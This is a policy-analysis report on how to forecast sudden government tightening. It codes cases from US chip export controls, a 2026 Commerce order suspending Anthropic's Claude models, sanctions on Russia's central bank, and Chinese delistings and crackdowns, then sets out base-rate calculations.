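The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies outside China. Any firm with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo needed a licence for these chips wherever it operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) dates this requirement to 17 November 2023, when the rule came into force.

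The 2023 rule gave 31 days of notice, which would put it just outside a definition of abrupt tightening with a thirty-day cut-off. But on 23 October, six days after BIS released the rule, the government told Nvidia that the licensing requirement applied immediately to its main data-centre chips. A dataset built only from the Federal Register would therefore exclude the case, while one that also used Nvidia's filings to investors would include it. It is better to code the notice that the most affected company received and record the official date beside it.

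Three days after the release, China announced that it would require permits to export some kinds of graphite, a battery material. Nvidia designed a new chip, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

The December 2024 rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and to more chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad. Suppliers had been free to sell this memory to China for the 2.2 years since the first chip rule. BIS released the main document, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), on 2 December, and the Federal Register printed it on 5 December. The rule took effect on the day of its release, though companies had until the end of the month to comply with some parts. In a companion measure, BIS added 140 names to the Entity List. On 3 December, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

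These three rules all tightened controls, but US policy has also loosened at times. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of licence applications for some chips bound for China in January 2026. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards tighter controls since October 2022 that has come "in fits and starts", which seems right. A forecaster who counted only tightenings would miss easings like the one in January 2026.

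### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

From January 2025 the Trump administration took a hands-off approach to AI developers. In his first week, President Trump revoked a 2023 Biden order that had required companies to report safety tests of their largest models, and signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Four months later the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, saying it would have stifled innovation.

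Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept the vetting of new models voluntary. Just Security noted that the administration took credit in the order for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked closely with several departments while they developed this approach.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general sale and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

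Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

The government reportedly acted because of a weakness that outside researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce gave no specific details in the letter and made no public case for it, so its reasoning has to be inferred. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the general public. If they could fail, a foreign intelligence service might get it through an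 ordinary subscription, which is close to the risk that the legal provision behind the letter addresses. Officials could also lift a restriction if the concern proved exaggerated, but could not undo an attack.

Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that officials had responded disproportionately. It said that other publicly sold models, some of them less capable, could already do everything in the researchers' report, and that nobody had shown it a case of real harm. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. It also objected to the procedure, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. It called the order a probable misunderstanding.

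The outcome fits either account. Anthropic trained an additional safeguard that addresses the reported weakness but also blocks more harmless requests. The company says testers from Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the order looks unnecessary. But the order led Anthropic to fix the weakness in under three weeks. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result.

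Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came under limits in the same period, so a grudge against Anthropic is less likely to be the whole explanation, though it may have played a part.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Although the controls were gone, the company could less easily decline vetting that had been voluntary on 2 June.

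The length of the tolerance period here depends on the starting point. The two models had been on sale for three days. Foreigners had used American general-purpose chatbots for 3.5 years, since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first BIS opinion on remote use of software was issued in 2009, 17 years earlier. The rule for starting the clock gives 3.5 years, because the practice that Commerce ended was foreign use of a powerful hosted model, which did not exist in anything like its present form before late 2022. A forecaster who coded three days would wrongly conclude that no tolerance preceded the tightening.

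Commerce had often sent is-informed letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known use of export control powers of its kind.

### Remote access to chips, November 2026

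The chip rules of 2022 to 2024 governed where chips went and who bought them, but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that put rented computing capacity and hosted software outside export controls. The opinion mattered little until October 2022, when Chinese firms could no longer buy the chips and so had a reason to rent them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that by 2026 they could rent Nvidia's best processors by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

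Officials and members of Congress knew that the controls did not cover remote access to chips. The Republican congressman Michael Lawler told the House that remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, and the House passed a bill to close the gap. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences to obtain advanced chips, but rented chips remained outside the controls until BIS published its interim final rule on 19 November.

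BIS put the new licence requirement on the chips but did not restrict renting them, and it did not reverse its 2009 opinion. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export control law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers chips sold for another purpose if their owner later puts them to this use.

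The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI companies used in 2023 and 2024. An H100 carries out 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers provides about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If its owner instead has two sites with 400 H100s each, linked so that they can share work, BIS adds them together, and the total of about 12.7 million is above the threshold. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them are needed to reach it.

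BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whether or not the user is Chinese. It described these countries as having a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips would be sent on to forbidden destinations. Companies with American headquarters can still receive chips there if the exporter files monthly reports. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media. BIS also warned countries that tolerate evasion that they could face import restrictions or Entity List additions.

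The 90-day grace period for data centres that already had such customers runs until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without a licence after that date may "face future export restrictions". The penalty is indirect because an operator in Malaysia already has its chips, and the strongest threat BIS can make is to cut off further deliveries. The public can comment until 19 January, so BIS could in principle change the rule before the grace period ends.

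The apparent trigger was the controversy over Jensen Huang, though that attribution needs care. He had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the affair.

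However, a week is too short to write a rule that runs to 132 pages (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that officials were completing the rule before it came out, and also suggested that it could help Commerce answer its critics. The scandal most likely determined when the government acted, and had much less influence on what it did.

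Disagreement inside the government had delayed related action. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In this example of friction, the truce between the two countries informally blocked action until a scandal made delay more embarrassing than acting.

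Even the number of days of notice depends on which document a coder uses. The rule took legal effect on publication on 19 November. The BIS press release is dated 15 November, the text went on display on the 16th, and the Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, so a coder could record four days, three or none. Three is the best figure, because companies could first read the text on the 16th.

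Whether the renting was legal beforehand is also disputed. Most commentators treat it as lawful, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made contestable assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments. The case counts as tolerance either way, because the government had left the general practice alone for 4.1 years.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November and asked for talks. It said the new curbs went against agreements between Trump and Xi Jinping. BIS presented the curbs as a modest step, a "logical extension" of existing licensing, as quoted in *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The rule came into force on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two men were warm in public and left the dispute over chips unresolved.

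### The seven cases compared

| Case | Years of tolerance | Rule already existed? | Trigger | Instrument | Days of notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | 6.6 | No | Indictment over Iran; failing trade talks | Entity List addition | 1 | Temporary licence after four days, renewed until August 2020 |
| Huawei extension, May 2020 | 1.0 | Yes | Huawei's use of foreign factories | Interim final rule | 0 (120 for chips in production) | Wider version in August 2020 |
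| First chip rule, October 2022 | 7.6 | Only for some customers, such as military users | None | Interim final rule | 0 to 14 | Nvidia redesigned its chips; allies added controls |
| Second chip rule, October 2023 | 0.9 | Yes | Redesigned chips | Interim final rule | 31 (6 for Nvidia) | Chinese permits for graphite; another redesign |
| Third chip rule, December 2024 | 2.2 | Yes | None | Interim final rule | 0 (29 for some parts) | Chinese ban on three minerals; US eased some licensing in January 2026 |
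| Claude models, June 2026 | 3.5 | No | Reported weakness in safeguards | Is-informed letter | 0 | Partly lifted after 14 days, fully after 18 |
| Remote access, November 2026 | 4.1 | Yes, for buying chips | Nvidia and Megaspeed affair | Interim final rule | 3 (90 for existing services) | China threatened countermeasures |

### Direction, timing and scope

Calling all seven cases surprises hides the differences that matter most to a forecaster. A measure can surprise people because it reversed the government's recent direction, came at an unexpected time, or went further than anyone had prepared for.

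Only the June 2026 order was surprising in its direction, because it reversed a hands-off policy that had lasted seventeen months. Even Anthropic, which was in regular contact with officials about the subject, released its models without expecting the letter. The order's timing and scope were also surprising, but a forecaster who did not expect tightening would not have considered them.

The Huawei listing was surprising mainly for its timing. In 2018 Congress had voted to bar federal agencies from buying the company's equipment, and the ZTE order that year had shown that Commerce was willing to cut a large Chinese firm off from its American suppliers. Informed people could see that Huawei was at risk, but they had little reason to expect the listing in mid-May. The speed with which the government issued a temporary licence suggests that it had not fully planned for the disruption to networks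 that depended on Huawei.

If the three chip rules and the Huawei extension were surprising at all, it was because of their scope. By September 2022 it was reasonable to expect limits on the best AI chips, but the ban on American engineers' support for advanced Chinese factories went well beyond that. In 2023 few people could have been surprised that BIS acted against chips designed to sit just under its threshold, but the requirement based on a company's headquarters was harder to predict. By December 2024 another tightening was close to routine.

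The November 2026 rule was partly predictable. The House bill had made its direction clear. Its timing was half expected, since The Information had reported that it was nearly ready, but one could reasonably have guessed that the president would wait until after his meeting with Xi. The list of five countries was probably the largest surprise for the companies affected. The Megaspeed affair, which centred on Singapore and Malaysia, may explain why those two were listed, but not why Brazil was.

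These judgements rely on hindsight, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. A more reliable method is for someone who does not know the outcome to rate surprise using only documents that predate the announcement. Market prices would be better still where they exist.

The second column of the codes, on whether a rule already existed, separates the cases quite well. In four cases, BIS already restricted the same customer or a close substitute. Tolerance lasted about 2 years on average in those cases, and none of them was a surprise in direction. In the other three, tolerance averaged 5.9 years, and one case reversed the government's stated policy. Part of the gap in duration comes from the coding, because tolerance of a loophole cannot begin before the rule that created it. Seven cases are also far too few for the averages to mean much.

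The difference in direction is easier to trust because it has a plausible mechanism. Once BIS controls a product, companies look for ways around the control, and officials see each workaround as a failure of their own rule. A forecaster can then assume that more restriction is likely and focus on when it will come and how broad it will be. For a practice that BIS has never controlled, such as the sale of access to AI models before June 2026, the harder problem is estimating whether the government will act at all.

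## Sanctions, delistings and crackdowns in finance and in China

Existing rules are less useful for predicting the next tightening in finance and in Chinese regulation than they were for chip controls. Before each of the six measures below, the government already had a relevant rule or legal power, but it waited between two and 22 years to act forcefully. Several of the old rules had hardly ever been enforced, and an unenforced rule gives forecasters little idea of when enforcement will start.

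These cases are coded the same way as the export control cases, except that "rule already existed" now covers any restriction the acting government had already imposed and any power it held but had not used.

### Russia's central bank reserves

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. The United States, the European Union and eleven other countries responded with limited sanctions. They restricted trade in arms and oil equipment, cut particular banks off from some kinds of finance, and banned travel by people involved in the annexation (Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2022, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). Russia's central bank could still hold and trade dollars and euros, and by early 2022 it had about $630 billion in reserves. The United States added only a few targeted measures in the meantime, including a 2021 ban on American banks buying new bonds directly from the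 central bank.

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 26 February the allies publicly committed to stopping Russia's central bank from using its reserves to blunt the sanctions, and on 28 February the US Treasury banned Americans from all transactions with the bank. According to *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022), this immobilised any assets the bank held in the United States or with Americans elsewhere. Treasury acted under an executive order from the previous year, so it needed no new legal authority. Tolerance had lasted about eight years, counted from Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

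Treasury gave the least notice where the target could most easily have escaped. Its tighter limits on Russian government debt, issued on 22 February, took effect a week later. Two directives of 24 February, on foreign banks' accounts at American banks and on new debt and shares of Russian companies, gave 30 days, according to the Federal Register (2022). The measure against Russia's central bank came with no notice beyond the allies' announcement two days earlier. The four notice periods average 17 days, which is a poor guide to any of them, especially the harshest, which took effect fastest.

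By mid-February, few informed people doubted that an invasion would bring sanctions, since Western governments had been threatening them for months. The allies surprised them by freezing the reserves of so large an economy. Treasury also licensed some energy transactions the same day, much as BIS had softened the Huawei listing after four days.

The freeze on Russia's reserves was more dramatic than the sanctions' effect on trade. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate that the 2022 and 2023 sanctions cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary trade diversion would explain. In 2024 the reserves were still frozen, and the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, backed by the income from those reserves.

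### Chinese companies with uninspected auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. China would not give the board full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, but Chinese companies kept selling shares in New York. The board began publishing the names of affected companies in 2010, so tolerance lasted about ten years.

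A fraud helped end the long US tolerance of uninspected audits. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented sales. The next month the Senate passed a bill on such audits that had been pending for a year, and the president signed it in December as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

As first passed, the Act required three consecutive years of blocked inspections before a trading ban. The count starts when the PCAOB finds that a foreign government is obstructing its inspectors, and the SEC then identifies the companies whose annual reports rely on an auditor in that country. The board made its first finding against China in December 2021, so the earliest bans could have come in 2024.

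China gave way long before that. It softened its position in April 2022, according to the law firm Orrick (2022), and signed an agreement with the board on 26 August. The board then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test the agreement. The board (PCAOB, 2022) reported that its inspectors alone chose whom to inspect, saw complete working papers and could question anybody involved. They examined eight audits at two firms, including some of a kind China had previously treated as too sensitive. On 15 December the board withdrew its 2021 findings, which reset the count to zero.

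The length of the countdown could also change. Two weeks after the board's decision, Congress cut the required period from three years to two. If the board had found obstruction again that December, the annual reports filed in 2023 would have completed the second year, and bans could have started a year earlier than under the original Act.

Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, still left the New York Stock Exchange voluntarily, announcing their decision in August 2022, two weeks before the agreement. A forecast that every large Chinese company would keep its American listing was therefore wrong, even though the SEC banned no Chinese company under the Act. A forecasting question about delisting needs to specify whether it covers only SEC bans or also voluntary departures.

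Delisting came up again during the 2025 trade war. In February the president ordered a review of auditing standards for companies covered by the Act. In April, when an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about removing Chinese shares from American exchanges, he said everything was on the table. But the inspections were continuing, so the Act gave the SEC no grounds for a ban.

By October 2026 Washington was scrutinising the inspection agreement more closely. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China that month, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting senior officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* promises inspections in China and Hong Kong at current levels. The visit and the budget commitment suggest that a new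 finding is unlikely soon, but they are weaker evidence about whether politicians will look for another way to delist Chinese companies.

Only two mainland Chinese companies made their American stock market debut in the first half of 2026, and together they raised $59.5 million, a five-year low, according to *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* (Wu, 2026). More than 50 others were waiting for Beijing's permission to list in the United States, so demand for American listings had not disappeared.

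### Three telecoms companies, January 2021

A presidential order removed China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from the New York Stock Exchange in two months, when the audit law's count had only just begun. The order's legal basis dated from 1998, when Congress told the Pentagon to publish a list of companies operating in the United States with ties to China's military, and let the president use emergency economic powers against them. The Pentagon did not publish a list until June 2020.

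On 12 November 2020, nine days after losing the presidential election, Donald Trump signed an order banning Americans from buying securities of the 31 companies then on the list. The ban took effect on 11 January 2021, after 60 days' notice. No single event prompted the order, though the administration had pressed a federal pension fund to drop Chinese shares in May 2020.

The period of tolerance lasted 22.1 years if measured from the 1998 law, but only 0.4 years if measured from when the Pentagon first named two of the three companies. The longer figure fits the definition better, because the government had the power to act throughout and knew in general terms what it was tolerating. But the shorter one would have been more useful in the summer of 2020. Once the Pentagon had published names after 21 years of ignoring its instructions, a forecaster had good reason to expect further action.

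The order did not name the three companies' American shares, and the exchange struggled to work out whether it covered them. On 31 December the exchange announced that it would delist the companies. It dropped the plan on 4 January and revived it on 6 January, after Treasury told it that the ban applied. Trading stopped on 11 January. A forecast based on the exchange's announcements would have changed twice in a week, although the order had not changed.

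The companies lost little, because their American shares made up only about 2% of their stock. President Biden replaced the order in June 2021 and kept all three on the new list.

The Pentagon still publishes a list of this kind under a newer law, and added 65 entities in June 2026. Being listed does not by itself stop Americans from trading a company's shares. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that in July two Republican lawmakers, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott, asked the SEC to suspend trading for ten business days in any company from a "foreign country of concern" that the government adds to a sanctions list. If the SEC agreed, each addition could bring an abrupt tightening without notice.

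### China's crackdown on platforms, mining and tutoring

China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2008, but for 12 years officials hardly applied it to internet companies, which grew very powerful. One reason was that many of these companies used variable interest entities, whose legality was unclear. These are sets of contracts that give foreign investors the profits of a Chinese business they are not allowed to own. The commerce ministry avoided examining mergers by companies that used them, as the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explained in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*.

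The change came with Ant Group, a payments and lending company linked to the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 Ant was preparing the largest share sale in history when Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma attacked China's financial regulation in a speech. Regulators were already worried. Ant presented itself as a technology company, which spared it many of the requirements on lenders and, by Zhang's estimate, earned it four times the valuation of a financial firm. On 3 November, ten days after the speech and two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale.

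On Christmas Eve the competition regulator announced an investigation of Alibaba in a single sentence on its website. The company's shares fell by more than 13% the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, a record under Chinese competition law, and the shares rose 7%. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that she thinks the regulator inflicted the reputational damage deliberately. The announcement cost shareholders more than 35 times as much as the fine, so a dataset that records only formal penalties would date the tightening four months late and understate its size.

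The campaign spread to industries that had nothing to do with Ant:

- **Cryptocurrency mining.** On 21 May 2021 a cabinet committee said that it would crack down on bitcoin mining. Provinces ordered mines to close over the following weeks, and a formal national notice followed in September. Officials had proposed phasing out the industry in April 2019, then dropped the idea that November, so tolerance lasted 2.1 years from the proposal. Estimates of China's share of world mining fell from over 40% to nothing by July, then recovered to about a fifth in September as miners went underground.
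- **Private tutoring.** On 24 July 2021 the Communist Party and the cabinet banned companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects, and from raising money on stock markets to do so. The cabinet had introduced licensing rules for tutors in August 2018, 2.9 years earlier. Xi Jinping had criticised the industry in March and chaired a meeting that approved the plan in May, so the direction was public. The ban on profit was the surprise. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost more than half its market value in a day when the text leaked, and later dismissed 60,000 people.

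| Measure | Years of tolerance | Rule already existed? | Trigger | Instrument | Days of notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian central bank, February 2022 | 8.0 | Yes, on its new bonds | Invasion of Ukraine | Treasury directive | 0 | Energy licence the same day; Russian counter-sanctions |
| Audit law, December 2020 | About 10 | Yes, but China blocked it | Luckin Coffee fraud | Act of Congress | Three years, later two | China allowed inspections in 2022; no bans |
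| Telecoms delistings, January 2021 | 22.1 | Unused power only | None | Executive order | 60 | Exchange reversed itself twice; Biden kept the ban |
| Ant and other platforms, November 2020 | 12.3 | Yes, hardly enforced | Jack Ma's speech | Suspended share sale, then competition cases | 0 | 18-month campaign, eased in early 2022 |
| Crypto mining, May 2021 | 2.1 | Yes, on trading | None | Cabinet committee statement, then provincial orders | 0 to about 30 | National ban; some mining resumed secretly |
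| Tutoring, July 2021 | 2.9 | Yes, licensing | None | Party and cabinet directive | 0 | Companies closed or became non-profit |

Two of the six cases fail a thirty-day test of abruptness, the audit law by years and the telecoms order by a month. They are still worth comparing with the others because they involve the same governments and some of the same companies, and the contrast shows how a published date helps a forecaster.

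The median tolerance is nine years, compared with an average of about two in the export control cases where BIS already had a rule. One likely reason tolerance was shorter in those cases is that BIS was enforcing its rules. A coder should therefore record whether officials were enforcing the earlier rule and whether people were openly getting around it.

### Zhang's model of Chinese regulation

Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) explains the crackdown with what she calls the dynamic pyramid model. China's top leaders are at the apex, with regulators below them and companies and the public at the base. Regulators answer to the leaders, so their safest course depends on what the leaders seem to want.

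A regulator who intervenes while the leaders favour an industry, or while their wishes are unclear, risks contradicting them, so most regulators do very little and problems build up. When the leaders signal that they want control, the same officials try to show loyalty and do too much, partly because agencies compete for authority. Reports of the damage then reach the leaders slowly and lose accuracy on the way up the hierarchy, so the leaders correct course late and abruptly. Zhang calls these three features hierarchy, volatility and fragility. She sees the same sequence in China's handling of Covid, which went from early laxity to severe lockdowns and then to the removal of nearly all restrictions overnight.

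The friction here is officials' uncertainty about their superiors. This is also consistent with Chan and Zhao's explanation for the large jumps in Chinese provincial spending, though their evidence on information was weak.

The model is hard to test because inaction counts as holding back and action counts as overshooting, so almost any history fits unless somebody defines a proportionate response beforehand. The easing of early 2022 is the best evidence for overshoot, because leaders who were content with the results would have had less reason to change course after 18 months. But China's economy was also suffering from a property slump and lockdowns, which might have led them to ease even a well-judged policy.

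Zhang's account of Ant also complicates the idea that regulators wait for a signal. She says financial regulators wanted to stop the share sale because they feared a bubble, and that they reported Ma's speech to the leadership themselves. If so, the signal started with the regulators. The government was already preparing some of the tightening before the speech. It had published draft amendments to the Anti-Monopoly Law in January 2020 and a draft data security law that July. Someone following Chinese legislation would have expected stricter rules for platforms in 2021 without any theory of the pyramid, although probably not a cancelled share sale.

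Some fields do not swing between tolerance and crackdown. Zhang told Hendrix that the Cyberspace Administration of China has been consistently strict about online content since 2018, when it began to require security assessments for services that can mobilise public opinion. It went on to regulate recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI. China's leaders have always cared about political speech, so their signal has always been clear and regulators have had no long period of inaction to correct. The model seems to work best for industries that the leaders like for economic reasons and distrust for political ones.

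It is therefore most useful after a tightening has started. On 2 November 2020 it could not have shown when a crackdown would come. After 3 November it gave good grounds for expecting action against other technology companies, and the competition, mining and tutoring measures came within nine months. Zhang described Chinese regulation to The Strategist as repeated cycles of easing and tightening, and there are signs of another tightening. *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026) reports that by June 2026 closer official scrutiny of foreign capital was forcing more companies to give up the offshore ownership structures used for a decade of overseas listings.

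### Do sanctions come singly or in waves?

The fourth release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, the largest public record of sanctions, covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Yalcin and colleagues define a case by a distinct official document or media report, such as an American executive order or an EU decision, and classify each by type, objective and how well it worked. They warn that a rise in the number of cases does not mean a proportional rise in economic impact.

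Sanctions clearly come in waves, both over decades and within a few years. VoxEU reports that the use of sanctions rose by 59% in the 1990s and by 73% in the 2010s. The end of the Cold War explains much of the first increase, because the great powers stopped blocking one another at the United Nations. The second came with rivalry between the United States and China and with better American machinery for enforcing sanctions. In the short run, the number of cases in force has grown like this, with the 2020 figure taken from the third release and the rest from the fourth:

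| Year | Growth in active cases | Active cases if 2019 = 100 | New sanctions regimes against Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11.9% | 112 | Few |
| 2021 | 31.2% | 147 | Few |
| 2022 | 25% | 184 | 25 |
| 2023 | 23% | 226 | 8 |

The number of active cases more than doubled in four years. Governments lifted very few sanctions, so the total would have grown even if new cases had arrived at a steady pace, but new cases also reached record levels. The count of individual targets fluctuates more. Governments added 11,097 names to sanctions lists in 2022 and 6,058 in 2023, according to *Year in Review*, an analysis by the data company Castellum.AI.

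Some of the clustering comes from how cases are counted. After leaving the EU, Britain kept the EU's sanctions under its own name, and the database counted these as new British cases. The largest one-year jump in the number of countries under American sanctions came in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union broke up and one sanctioned country became many. Some totals are also inconsistent. Yalcin and colleagues report 38 regimes against Russia in 2022, eight additions in 2023 and then a total of 56, although 38 plus eight is 46.

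Other choices hide how sanctions cluster in time. If one country imposed several sanctions on the same target in a single year, Syropoulos and colleagues merged them into one case. This reduced 196 entries to 53, and most of the duplicates concerned Russia in 2022. An annual database also cannot show that the four Treasury directives came within a week of one another.

Base rates are usually more useful when they count the events that set off rounds of sanctions rather than individual regimes. Russia's actions against Ukraine set off large rounds in two of the ten years from 2014 to 2023 (2014 and 2022). A forecaster who treated the 33 regimes of 2022 and 2023 as separate events would count more than three a year over the decade and expect a new round almost every year. That forecast would have been wrong every year from 2015 to 2021. Once a round has begun, however, the number of regimes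 becomes the better guide, because more measures and more participating countries are then very likely. Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea all joined in 2022. A later section models this clustering statistically.

### Countdowns and shocks

Some restrictions are tied to a published deadline, and others follow a shock. The audit law is the clearest example of the first kind, and the stay of the Affiliates Rule, which expires on 10 January 2027, is another. In these cases forecasters already know the earliest date the restriction could take effect, and they need to estimate whether anybody will meet the condition, extend the deadline or change the law.

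Suppose someone asks whether the SEC will ban trading in any Chinese company under the audit law by the end of 2029. The board would first have to find that China was obstructing inspections again. It can do so at any time, and its chair said in 2022 that it would not hesitate if China denied access, as Bloomberg Law's *China ADR-Delisting Threat Eases as US Gets Access to Audits* reports. The obstruction would then have to last through two rounds of annual reports. Illustrative judgements might be:

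- a 20% chance of a new finding by the end of 2027;
- a 50% chance that China still refuses access a year later, given that it backed down within a year last time;
- a 90% chance that no one postpones or waives the ban.

Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9%. With a deadline of December 2027, the probability would be close to zero, because even a finding made tomorrow would not leave time for two years of reports. Only a change in the law would shorten the wait, and Congress has already shortened it once. The forecaster should also add a separate estimate for an executive order like the one against the telecoms companies, which has no waiting period.

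A shock can happen at any time, so the forecast is the chance that it happens in a given period multiplied by the chance that the government then responds in the way the question describes. If a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance a year that a major economy invades a neighbour, and a 75% chance that Western governments would then freeze its reserves, the annual forecast is 3%. It stays at 3% next year if nothing has changed, unlike the forecast for a countdown, which should change as each deadline passes.

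After the shock, forecasters have only days to raise their estimate from 3% to 75%. Treasury froze the Russian reserves four days after the invasion. Sanctions on Iraq also came four days after it occupied Kuwait in 1990, and the Shanghai exchange stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Ma's speech. Forecasters who review their estimates once a month would have missed all three, so most of the useful work has to happen in advance, by writing down what each government would probably do if the event occurred.

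## How to build a base rate for sudden tightening

The 4% a year in the example about frozen reserves was only an illustration. A forecaster can replace a guess like that by counting how often the event has happened and dividing by the time in which it could have happened. There are six steps:

1. Define the event.
2. List the situations in which it could have happened.
3. Count the events and add up how long each situation was exposed.
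4. Divide the count by the exposure to get a yearly rate.
5. Convert the rate into a probability for the period in question.
6. State how uncertain the answer is.

Calculating the base rate takes a few minutes. Careful forecasters disagree mostly about how to define sudden tightening and which cases to list, and those choices can double or halve the result.

### Defining the event and the exposure

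Suppose the question is whether the US government will restrict an AI model that is already on sale. A forecaster could define this as the government requiring an American company to get a licence before giving some or all foreign customers access to a model it has released. This definition excludes orders against unreleased models and a company's own decision to withdraw a model. Because the Commerce Department sends such orders as private letters, a public statement by the company can serve as proof.

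Counting from ChatGPT's launch, as in the earlier coding of this case, gives 4.0 years of exposure up to early December 2026. Counting from the 2009 BIS opinion on hosted software would make the event look about four times rarer.

The unit of exposure should be calendar years when estimating the chance that the government will abruptly order tighter controls on anyone, and company-years when estimating the chance for a particular company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have sold chatbots for a combined total of about 11.4 company-years, and only one of the three has received such an order.

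### From a count to a probability

Let k be the number of events and T the years of exposure. The simplest estimate of the yearly rate is λ = k/T. If events arrive independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one in the next t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

With one event in 4 years, the annual rate λ is 0.25 and the chance of at least one event in the next year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. That is slightly below 25% because some years would contain more than one event.

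This formula breaks down when nothing has happened yet. On 11 June 2026 the count for released AI models was zero, so the formula gave a probability of zero, and the order to Anthropic arrived the next day. A better version allows for the fact that nobody knows the true rate:

P(at least one in time t) = 1 − (T/(T+t))^(k+0.5)

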